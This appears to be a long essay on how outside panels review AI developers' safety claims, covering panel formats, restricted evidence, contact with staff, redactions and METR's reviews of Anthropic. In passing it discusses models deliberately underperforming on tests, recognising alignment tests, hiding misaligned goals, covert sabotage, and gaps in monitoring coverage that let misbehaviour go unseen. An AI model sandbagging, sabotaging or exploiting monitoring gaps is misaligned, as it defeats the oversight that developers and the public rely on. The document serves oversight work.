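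Remote work should also let a developer recruit from further away, though NIH has not seen this benefit. NIH recruited almost the same proportions of women, minority scientists, senior professors and people from the western United States for its in-person and video panels, and similar numbers of new reviewers. But it recruits mainly within one country that has many qualified scientists. An Australian case is closer to AI safety, where experts are few and often have ties to the developers.

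The Cancer Council of New South Wales wanted to fund research on pancreatic cancer, but most local experts were applicants or had other conflicts of interest. It recruited five American specialists and ran a Delphi process online. The specialists scored the ten best proposals in three rounds over 16 days, and the two lowest-ranked were dropped after each round, which left four to fund. The reviewers said more discussion would have helped. A trial with five reviewers and ten proposals is too small to show that the method picks the right proposals, but the council did get a panel without the local conflicts.

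Some people also hope that junior reviewers will speak more freely when they are not in the same room as a famous professor. The NIH survey gives little support for this, since reviewers were slightly less confident voicing opinions by video than in person. The Center for Scientific Review does not break these answers down by rank, so the average could hide a gain for junior reviewers and a loss for senior ones. The anonymous rounds of a Delphi process are a more dependable way to get candid opinions from junior reviewers.

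### Evidence that cannot leave the developer's premises

Reviewers of AI safety evaluations often can't read test records at home, as grant reviewers can with proposals. For example, reviewers from METR and Redwood Research who examined OpenAI's monitoring system used devices that never left OpenAI's premises. If only two of a panel's six members travel to read the transcripts, the other four have to judge the evidence from a description.

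A video call does not solve this problem, since the two readers may not be allowed to show the others a transcript or quote from it. They also hold information that the rest of the panel lacks, which groups tend to handle badly. The panel can reduce the damage in several ways:

- At least two members read the restricted evidence for each claim on which the conclusion depends, and rate it separately before they compare notes.
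- The readers ask the developer to clear particular passages for the whole panel, and the report lists any refusals.
- Members who have seen only a summary mark their ratings accordingly, and the coordinator counts them separately.
- The developer provides secure reading rooms in several cities, or secure laptops, so that more members can see the original.

The panel also needs somewhere private to talk. If it discusses restricted evidence over the developer's video system, the developer may be able to listen or record. A contract can forbid this, but reviewers can't easily check that the developer complies. Meeting in a private room, with the developer's staff and devices outside, is simpler. Written deliberation has a similar weakness, because every message about restricted evidence is another document to protect.

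### Choosing a format

The table below is inferred from grant review and from the access terms that AI developers have set, not from tests of AI review panels. A claim is "split" if at least one member rated it 1 to 3 and at least one rated it 7 to 9.

| Does the conclusion depend on the claim? | First ratings | Where members can read the evidence | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not split | Anywhere | Written comments, no meeting |
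| No | Split | Anywhere | Exchange of written reasons, then a short video call if the split remains |
| Yes | Not split | Anywhere | Written evidence from each member, then video, with one member arguing against the majority |
| Yes | Split | Anywhere | A long video session on that claim alone, then a meeting in person if the second ratings are still split |
| No | Either | Only under the developer's control | Two members read it and write a summary that the developer clears for the others |
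| Yes | Either | Only under the developer's control | Everyone who rates the claim reads the original, then meets in a private room on or near the site |

The panel discusses important claims even when the first ratings agree, because those ratings can't reveal an objection that only one member knows about. The Swiss results support saving meetings for disputed claims, because written scores and panel decisions differed most on those claims, but they don't show that the panels' decisions were better.

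The coordinator can't choose the format for each claim until the first ratings are in, which may be too late to book flights and secure rooms. The panel should reserve a date for an in-person meeting at the start and cancel it if no claim needs one. If the panel meets by video instead, the observer should record how long members discuss each claim and who speaks. Readers could then tell whether a discussion was rushed, which might not be clear from the ratings.

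## Informal communication and what its loss costs

Informal channels are any exchanges outside the agreed meetings and documents, such as conversations over lunch, private messages, or a question to an engineer in the corridor. Remote grant panels give about the same average scores as panels that meet in person, but those scores don't measure what remote members would have told each other informally. A developer can close informal channels by keeping reviewers off its premises, limiting whom they may talk to, or making its staff afraid to talk.

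### What people say only in conversation

Suppose an engineer who ran the virus test suspects that the model stopped trying on the longest questions. She can't prove it, so she leaves it out of the test report, but she might mention it to a reviewer over coffee. The reviewer would then know which transcripts to read first, even though the remark isn't evidence.

Conversation also helps reviewers find the right person to ask. Suppose only one of 30 employees knows about a fault in the scoring, and the developer lets the reviewers interview five of the 30, chosen at random. The reviewers have a 17% chance of interviewing that employee. If each of the others has a 30% chance of knowing whom to ask about scoring, and the reviewers may also interview the person they are referred to, their chance of reaching the right person rises to 86%. They lose this benefit if the developer approves only five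 names and refuses to add a sixth.

Reviewers usually receive documents after the work is finished. An engineer who mentions on Tuesday that the team will change the scoring rule on Friday gives them three days to object. If they first read about the change in the final report, they can object only after the team has seen the scores.

Many informal questions just clear up a misunderstanding. A reviewer who reads "refusals excluded" may not know whether the developer removed the refused questions from the total or counted them as wrong answers. A short message can settle this in minutes, whereas a formal query might take a week, longer than SecureBio had for its tests of Astra.

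Panel members need informal help from one another, for example when a virologist asks the statistician what an interval means. They should ask each other only factual questions until they have submitted their individual ratings. Reviewers at different organisations can also help each other. A group that tested an earlier version of the model may know whether an odd result is new, but a confidentiality agreement can prevent it from saying so without the developer's consent.

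### Evidence from other workplaces

Studies of offices and laboratories, none of them about AI evaluation, show how much contact is unplanned and how that contact changes when people stop sharing a building.

Kraut, Fish and colleagues (1990), in *Informal Communication in Organizations*, classified more than 100 conversations at a research and development organisation. The participants had scheduled only about one in eight. About half began because two people happened to meet, and in many of these the person who started the conversation had not planned to talk to the other. A review that permits only scheduled meetings would exclude most conversations of the kind in this study.

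Yang, Holtz and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Remote Work on Collaboration among Information Workers*, analysed the emails, calendars, messages and calls of 61,182 Microsoft employees in the United States during the first half of 2020. To separate the effects of remote work from other effects of the pandemic, they used the fact that some employees had already been working from home. They estimated that company-wide remote work reduced the share of collaboration time employees spent with people outside their group by about a quarter. Employees also communicated less in real time and more by email and message.

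*The Effect of Co-location on Human Communication Networks* (Carmody, Mazzarello and colleagues, 2022) uses email data from about 2,800 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to estimate that the loss of a shared workplace removed more than 4,800 weak ties from their network over 18 months. Weak ties connect distant parts of a network, so they often bring people information that their close colleagues don't have. Some of these ties came back after the university partly reopened in September 2021, especially between researchers who worked near one another.

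The MIT result is the most relevant to a review because outside reviewers start with few contacts among the developer's staff and have to make new ones. It suggests that reviewers should spend their first days on site, even if they do most of the reading elsewhere. The Microsoft result also supports this, since contact between different groups declined, and reviewers and engineers belong to different groups.

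These figures do not carry over to AI safety reviews. Microsoft's employees could still message anyone in the company, whereas a developer can forbid its staff to talk to reviewers, which may reduce contact by far more than a quarter. All three studies measured contact, not the quality of anyone's judgment, and nobody knows how many faults a review misses for each conversation that doesn't happen.

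### METR's conversations with Anthropic

When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in 2025, it could talk informally to Anthropic's staff and, with Anthropic's permission, to Apollo Research. According to METR, a few of its staff had commented on early drafts as individuals before the official review began. Anthropic then let a small METR team discuss the report with Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel, under a mutual nondisclosure agreement.

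Anthropic addressed some of METR's objections after METR raised them verbally. It also answered some of METR's follow-up questions on calls, and corrected its mistaken answer about training pressure after METR asked for details. METR could have asked for those details in a formal letter, so the correction is better evidence for letting reviewers ask follow-up questions than for informal communication.

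Another exchange shows both the benefit and the risk of informal communication. METR briefly considered testing Anthropic's monitors on MALT, its own dataset of model behaviours. It dropped the idea after consulting Anthropic's researchers, because the behaviours in MALT did not closely match those the monitors were meant to detect. The conversation probably saved METR from running a useless test, but it also meant that staff of the company under review had helped persuade a reviewer not to run a test of the company's monitors. Readers can judge the exchange only because METR described it in its report.

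### OpenAI dismisses three safety employees

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak was METR's contact in the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had worked on. Balesni was also trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

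Korbak and Balesni linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property.

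According to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting and had asked for the access to end when she no longer needed it, but the IT department failed to remove it. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said that a thorough investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said that the breach went beyond what the three described in their letter, and that the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It gave no further details because it generally keeps employment matters private. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, The Wall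 Street Journal had reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that.

In Korbak's case, both sides may be describing the same messages to METR and disagreeing about whether they broke a rule. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow the policies in place at the time. OpenAI calls the policies clear. It could support this by publishing the rules that applied in August, without revealing anything private about the three. Outsiders would still need to see the messages to know whether Korbak broke the rules.

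The dismissals can discourage other employees from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI was right. An employee who doesn't know which message got a colleague dismissed has a reason to send fewer messages of any kind. CNBC (2026) quotes Balesni as saying that former colleagues are afraid to speak and worry that someone will search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed his account. Balesni is a party to the dispute and was relaying what others told him, so his statement is weak evidence of how common the fear is.

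The three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that nobody has to guess what is allowed. OpenAI said that it agreed with their recommendations. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it, and he sees whether it writes clear and good rules as an early test of its sincerity. He accepts that a company may have good reasons for dismissing someone but be unable to publish them.

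The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but in November OpenAI appointed METR as one of four assessors. According to ITPro, OpenAI lists discussions with researchers and engineers among the resources the assessors receive. But Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with authorised employees. This rule at least makes clear to employees what is allowed on Apollo's project, as the three had asked, though it gives them far less freedom than the three wanted. Nothing published shows that the dismissals led to these terms, and OpenAI might have imposed them anyway to protect its secrets.

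### When Apollo may publish what employees say

Apollo's terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz, also bar it from publishing information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests that the information is true or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for two weeks in June. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the monitor's log, or if OpenAI attests to it. If there is no log and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can mention the refusal in the public report but not what the engineer said.

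The rule protects OpenAI and readers from hearsay, because the engineer may have misremembered the month or may not know that a second monitor was running. Under the rule, a published finding is based on a record or on a statement for which the company is responsible. Apollo can still use an unconfirmed remark to decide where to look, which is often the remark's main value.

But the rule excludes opinions, including well-informed ones. If five engineers separately tell Apollo that they don't trust the monitor, their distrust matters for its claim that reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. OpenAI is unlikely to attest that its engineers distrust the monitor, and no log will contain their doubts. Apollo would have to test the monitor itself, and if it ran out of time, readers might never learn of the engineers' doubts.

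A request for an attestation can also expose the person who spoke, because Apollo has to tell OpenAI which fact it wants confirmed. OpenAI approves Apollo's contacts and the terms require a record of formal conversations, so OpenAI could often work out who had mentioned the fact. An engineer who realises this may prefer not to tell Apollo anything.

Apollo could reduce this risk by asking about the June gap indirectly. It could send OpenAI 20 routine statements to confirm, one of which is "This monitor ran without interruption from 1 May to 31 August." OpenAI would then have no particular reason to think that anyone had mentioned June. METR's assurance checklist worked in a similar way, though not to protect a source.

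OpenAI should answer each statement with "true", "false", "we don't know" or "we decline to say", because a refusal can mean either that the statement is false or that the subject is confidential. A published count of each answer would let readers see whether refusals were rare. Apollo should also check the important answers against records, because an honest answer can be wrong.

### The case against private conversations

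The obvious risk of informal communication is a leak. An engineer chatting with evaluators may reveal a training method without noticing, and some evaluators also work with the company's rivals. Leaks can harm safety work too. The Information published an article about supposed new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues deny being the source and say the article undermined their attempt to persuade companies to limit such designs.

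OpenAI also has legal reasons for caution. ITPro reports that in November 2026, California's attorney general sued the company over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, which he said showed a "loss of control". A casual remark to an evaluator might become evidence in such a case. This risk justifies having lawyers advise employees on what they say, but it is a poor reason to keep evaluators from learning about faults.

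Developers can also use informal channels to lobby reviewers. Reviewers who may talk to anyone will meet employees who have a harmless explanation for every alarming result. Nine engineers who all say that a safeguard works may have learned it from the same internal presentation. A reviewer who treats their statements as nine independent pieces of evidence makes the same mistake as a panel that treats its members' opinions as independent when they all trained in the same place.

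Influence that leaves no record is the hardest problem to detect. In the NIH experiment, three readers raised their scores for the Molloy proposal after the chair commented on the panel's concerns. Researchers know about the comment because they recorded the meeting. If the chair had made it in the corridor, they would have seen the three scores change without knowing why. Two reviewers who agree on a rating over dinner create the same problem, and if they do so before the first ratings, the panel will also overestimate its reliability.

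These are good reasons to keep some subjects off limits and to record that a conversation took place, but they don't justify banning unscheduled conversation. A ban would stop an engineer from mentioning a doubt, but the developer could still lobby reviewers in official meetings, with prepared slides and its most persuasive staff.

### Substitutes for open conversation

If a developer will not allow unrestricted conversation, it should first give its staff a short written rule listing what they may discuss with named evaluators without asking, what needs approval and what they may never share. The rule should also state that the company will not punish an honest mistake about which category applies.

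The developer can then combine several kinds of controlled contact. The ratings in the table are judgments and not test results.

| Substitute | Doubts without proof | Finding the right person | Early warning | Clearing up misunderstandings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected interviews | Good | Good | Poor, unless repeated | Fair |
| Open question hours | Fair | Good | Fair | Good |
| Logged private contacts | Fair | Good | Good | Good |
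| Whistleblowing routes | Poor | Poor | Only for serious problems | Poor |

In a protected interview, a reviewer talks to one employee in private, and the notes identify the employee only by a general role. The developer should not know who took part. Anthropic's 2025 arrangement with METR allowed for this, but a single interview gives the employee little anonymity. With a dozen interviews, the developer would find it much harder to trace a remark to one person.

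An open question hour is a fixed time each week when any employee can talk to the reviewers, in a room or on a call, without an appointment. It partly replaces the chance meetings that Kraut and colleagues observed. Its weakness is that colleagues can see who attends. An engineer is less conspicuous if the reviewers join a regular team lunch, or if the call hides the list of participants.

The reviewer logs a private contact by noting the date, the employee's general role, the subject, and whether the conversation led to new evidence or changed a rating. The independent observer keeps the log, and the developer sees only the totals. An entry might read "12 March, engineer, scoring of refusals, led to a request for run 7". The log therefore records how the conversation influenced the review, but not what the employee said. Apollo has to keep a full record, which protects better against misquotation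 but makes candid remarks less likely.

Whistleblowing routes are for serious allegations, such as a manager ordering the team to hide a result. Few people would file a formal complaint because a model seems to give up on long questions. METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle on the sabotage report or the work behind it. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report, and that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its safety policy related to sabotage risks. The absence of reports is mildly reassuring, but there could also be none if staff had concerns and did not trust the procedure.

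The law may not protect an employee who reports a danger to an outside evaluator. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, protects certain employees of frontier AI developers who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the authority to act, but it does not list outside evaluators. A developer can close this gap by promising, in its contract with the evaluator, not to retaliate against staff who report such a danger to the review team.

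### Signs that a channel has closed

Nobody announces that staff have stopped talking, so the observer has to notice it. Several changes should make the observer suspicious:

- Employees who used to answer questions in minutes now take days, or copy in a lawyer.
- Different employees give the same answer in the same words.
- Nobody suggests a colleague who might know more.
- The same few approved people answer every question, whatever its subject.
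- Reviewers learn about a problem from the press that staff must have known about for weeks.

A log of when employees approach the reviewers unprompted lets the reviewers tell a real drop in contact from chance variation. If employees have made four such approaches a week on average, independently of one another, the chance of a week with none is e⁻⁴, or about 2%. If the average was only one a week, the chance of a week with none is 37%, and the chance of three such weeks in a row is 5%.

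Silence may have an innocent cause, such as a holiday, a deadline or a lack of anything new to report. Reviewers can check by asking about a subject where the records already show a minor fault. For example, if a run crashed twice, they might separately ask four engineers who worked on it whether anything went wrong. If none of them mentions the crashes, the reviewers should give little weight to anything else those engineers say went well.

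## Reporting, redaction and follow-up

Most readers of a review have only the published report, without access to transcripts or engineers. The developer has usually read the report first and may have removed parts of it. Readers can still weigh the conclusion if the reviewers explain how they reached it and what is missing from the report.

### What the report should contain

The entries in this table are invented, for a review of the virus test.

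| Contents | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Do the 200 questions show that the model cannot meaningfully help a novice? The developer decides on the release on 3 June. |
| Access received and refused | The reviewers read every question and answer. The developer refused them a version of the model without safety training, for security reasons. |
| Methods | Six reviewers rated 14 claims alone, discussed them by video and rated them again. They ran no tests. |
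| Ratings before and after discussion | "The questions cover the difficult steps": 3, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 before; 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 after |
| Dissent | One reviewer would fail this claim outright, because two of the steps have no question. |
| Conflicts of interest | One reviewer worked for the developer until 2024. The developer paid a fixed fee. |
| What the reviewers could not check | How the model would have answered the questions it refused. The missing answers could only raise its score. |

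Reviewers should distinguish between what the developer refused and what they themselves had no time to check. Otherwise, readers may blame the developer for a short deadline or the reviewers for a refusal. It also helps to state in which direction each gap could change the result, as in the entry on refused questions.

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6's abilities shows why readers need the original ratings. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) points out that three of the 16 had first called this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and METR could not tell whether they had felt pressure to do so. METR could raise this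 objection because Anthropic had published the original answers in another document.

### Four tests for a redaction

METR judges a developer's redactions by four tests:

- **Scope:** how much the developer removed, and what kind of material it was.
- **Justification:** whether the reviewers accept the reason that the developer gives in public.
- **Balance:** whether the redaction is a reasonable compromise between the developer's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency.
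- **Materiality:** whether the missing text bears on any of the reviewers' substantive disagreements with the developer.

Anthropic removed five passages from its public report on Opus 4.6, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that publishing them would have downsides for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. It had small reservations that one of the four "intellectual property" passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

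The tests can give very different results for two cuts in the same document. Suppose the developer of the virus model removes the text of question 40 and the number of questions the model refused, citing "public safety" for both. The reason is sound for question 40, which describes how to handle a dangerous virus, and readers lose little if the reviewers describe what kind of question it was. But publishing the number of refusals would not help anyone grow a virus. If the model refused 50 questions and the developer counted those as failures, the model got 90 right out of the 150 it attempted, or 60%. At that rate it would score 120 on the full set of 200, exactly the developer's danger threshold, so the cut would hide the best reason to doubt the developer's conclusion.

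METR's materiality test is a little too narrow because it covers only disagreements. Reviewers may also agree with a claim because of a confidential figure, and readers then have to take both the claim and the agreement on trust. METR partly solves this by marking where private evidence influenced its opinion.

The tests also apply only to text that the developer has cut from a document. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published what it told METR in private correspondence, some of which was important. Anthropic told METR that its scan of training environments for rewards that encourage a model to seek power had failed to run on 4% of them. It also disclosed faults in its tests of covert sabotage, which meant that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at sabotage than the published score suggested. These faults made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried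 that Anthropic's other experiments had undetected faults. METR reported all of this, which shows that reviewers can fill some gaps if the developer lets them publish what they learn.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case in which the missing text was close to the main conclusion. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version that METR read. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public sentence may have matched its best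 guess, but it did not show how close that guess was to two.

### METR's report on the pace of research at Anthropic

In November, METR published its own assessment of the same question, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The public version includes METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

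METR's study of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. It studied internal benchmark scores, computing use and staff numbers, and held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive to share even with METR. METR then sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, from which the company could redact anything non-public.

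METR reached three main conclusions, which Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes at length:

1. Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3.
2. Anthropic's use of AI in its research probably causes most of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.
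3. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, so the acceleration could increase. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and it is not confident in its current view.

The first conclusion has the most public support. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and estimated that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it reflects only one way of doing the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices gave estimates from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other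 companies' are.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave a fuller defence, which ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that the causes of the speedup are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about.

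On METR's four tests, these redactions are very wide in scope and clearly material. The justification is plausible, because a description of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help a competitor do the same. Outsiders cannot judge the balance without seeing the missing text. The safety and commercial reasons also support the same cuts, so outsiders cannot tell which one decided a doubtful case. The safety reason is weaker for numbers that give the size of an effect without revealing its cause. Yet the redactions also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

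METR could tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

Outsiders can still check part of the argument by plotting the scores of the Claude models that Anthropic has released. Mowshowitz concedes that these scores alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. That reading fails only when the unreleased models are included. Three of those finished training between July and October, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. If Anthropic releases them, others can run the same public benchmarks and see whether the scores agree, provided the released versions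 have not changed much.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to check. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, but the figures are private. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR calls such answers hard to interpret. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for drawing too much from a staff survey, partly because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. Anthropic removed the analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers cannot check the finding that matters most for what happens next.

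McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own. This makes it less likely that METR misread Anthropic's data, but it isn't independent confirmation, because he relies on the same data. A better check would be to let a second organisation read the full 100 pages under the same confidentiality terms and publish only whether the conclusions follow. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's more forceful suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. The result matters in practice because Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

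### The dispute over editorial control

In the week of 12 October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. One of its sources said the companies and reviewers kept clashing because information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be evidence about a model's risks.

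On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow timely publication and let evaluators disclose redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic announced its terms for METR's embedded team. It said it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices but can require narrowly defined redactions. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in them. OpenAI's position became clearer in November, when it agreed terms with Apollo Research.

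| Review | What the developer can keep out | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | Sensitive information, or the whole review | That the review is under way, and whether Anthropic redacted anything |
| METR on the pace of research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depend on it |
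| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Narrowly defined passages | Why it objects to a redaction, without revealing the content |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | What employees tell Apollo, unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | That OpenAI declined to attest, what Apollo could not examine, and how this limits its conclusions |

Anthropic did not use its veto over the Opus 4.6 review. METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how training had changed since the previous model, and says nothing else was redacted. But a veto can influence a review without being used, since reviewers may soften a draft to make sure it is published. METR could say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report, which gave it useful protection because people would have noticed if no review had followed. METR wants future agreements to cover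 redactions only.

Apollo's terms let readers learn about a refusal, but how much they learn depends on how specific Apollo can be. A reader who sees "Apollo saw no records of internal use before August" knows which claim to doubt, whereas "some information was unavailable" is too vague to show that. METR's embedded team can also dispute a particular redaction in public, a right that the published accounts of Apollo's terms do not mention. Neither arrangement gives an outsider the power to settle a dispute.

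A useful description of redactions can be short. Lucas Sato of METR listed what had been removed from one of METR's reports on an OpenAI model, including details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He added that none of the changes had affected METR's conclusions or tone. He gave this list in an online discussion, but it belongs in the report itself.

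### When the developer revises its report

METR graded only the corrected text of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, so readers could not tell what Anthropic had fixed. For Opus 4.6, METR published two reviews.

Anthropic shared its draft on 11 February 2026, and METR sent back a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic revised its report and shared the new version on 3 March. METR updated its review, submitted both versions to Anthropic for clearance the next day, and published them on 12 March.

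The March review lists two fewer significant issues and six fewer minor ones, and METR identifies each issue it removed. One of the significant issues concerned Anthropic's claim that models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous goals. Anthropic had assumed that such goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, and METR objected that they could also arise at other stages of training. After the revision, METR raised its rating of the claim's reasoning from "significant issue(s)" to "sufficient", and its own view from "mostly agree" to "agree".

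METR's other main objections remained. It thought that Opus 4.6 might recognise Anthropic's alignment tests, and that Anthropic had too little evidence on the upper limit of the model's abilities. It was still "uncertain" whether the model could hide misaligned goals. In both reviews, METR agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible.

The list of removed issues does not cover every change. In February, METR called the differences in training between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 "significant enough" to weaken any assurance based on the older model, but in March it called them "plausibly significant enough". Readers can find this change only by comparing the two documents, both of which METR published.

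METR recommends the February review because it covers the report as METR originally received it. That version shows how well Anthropic argued before it had outside help, which is useful to anyone reading a later Anthropic report that nobody has reviewed. The March review is better for judging the risk from Opus 4.6 itself because it takes account of more information. METR expected Anthropic to update its public report to resemble the March version, and promised another review if the changes materially affected METR's opinions.

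In its May review, METR found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. METR then updated its review to account for changes to the report, but reached the same verdict.

### Following up the recommendations

METR made nine recommendations in its Opus 4.6 reviews, but gave none of them an owner or a deadline. One was to test Anthropic's review processes by attacking them, including its monitoring of Claude Code. Two weeks later, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff had attacked part of Anthropic's monitoring. The exercise may count as partial completion, but the recommendation did not define completion. For a similar reason, OpenAI and METR had already disagreed about how many recommendations had been adopted in the gpt-oss review.

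The next table turns three of METR's recommendations into tasks that somebody can check. The owners, deadlines and tests are invented.

| Recommendation | Owner at the developer | Deadline | Test of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the monitoring of Claude Code from 10% to nearly all use | Head of internal security | Before staff start using the next model | The logs for a week that the reviewers choose show at least 95% coverage |
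| Replace the survey of 16 employees with stricter tests of dangerous abilities | Head of capability testing | Before the next risk report | The reviewers have seen the tasks, and the score that would refute the developer's claim, before testing starts |
| Find out how recognising a test affects the model's behaviour | Head of alignment testing | Before the next risk report | The developer publishes how often the model recognises tests and how it behaves when it does and does not |

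The owner should be a named person who controls the staff and budget for the work. A safety researcher who has to ask another department for engineers can't be responsible for extending the monitoring. Delay matters because low coverage can miss misbehavior entirely. If Anthropic monitors a random 10% of sessions and the model misbehaves in five sessions, there is a 59% chance that Anthropic monitors none of the five. At 95% coverage, it would almost certainly monitor at least one.

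Deadlines work better if they are tied to the developer's next decision, because a fixed date may fall after the next model is in use. For the same reason, reviewers should send each recommendation to whoever is responsible for acting on it as soon as they agree on it. METR's reviews of the sections on automated research in Anthropic's February and August risk reports came out on 8 May and 5 November. Anthropic could have been acting on their recommendations in the months before publication.

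When a task's deadline passes, its owner sends the evidence to the reviewers, who decide whether it meets the test. They publish the result, including any overdue tasks. The original contract should include payment for this work, because reviewers who must negotiate a new contract depend on the developer's goodwill again. If the same organisation reviews the developer's next report, it can begin with the unfinished tasks from the last one.

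Some events should reopen the review before any deadline:

- The developer trains or deploys a model outside the scope of the original conclusion.
- An assumption fails. METR wanted Anthropic to state that its conclusion depends on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, possibly with weaker safeguards. If one starts doing so, the claim about sabotage at other developers needs another look.
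- A serious incident occurs. METR said that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major one.
- Material that the developer had refused or redacted becomes available and contradicts a finding.
- The developer misses the deadline for a recommendation on which the conclusion depends.

When reviewers reopen a review, they go back to the list of claims and re-rate only those that depend on the changed fact. They could have ten working days to announce whether the conclusion stands, needs a correction or no longer holds, and the developer should not cite it in the meantime.
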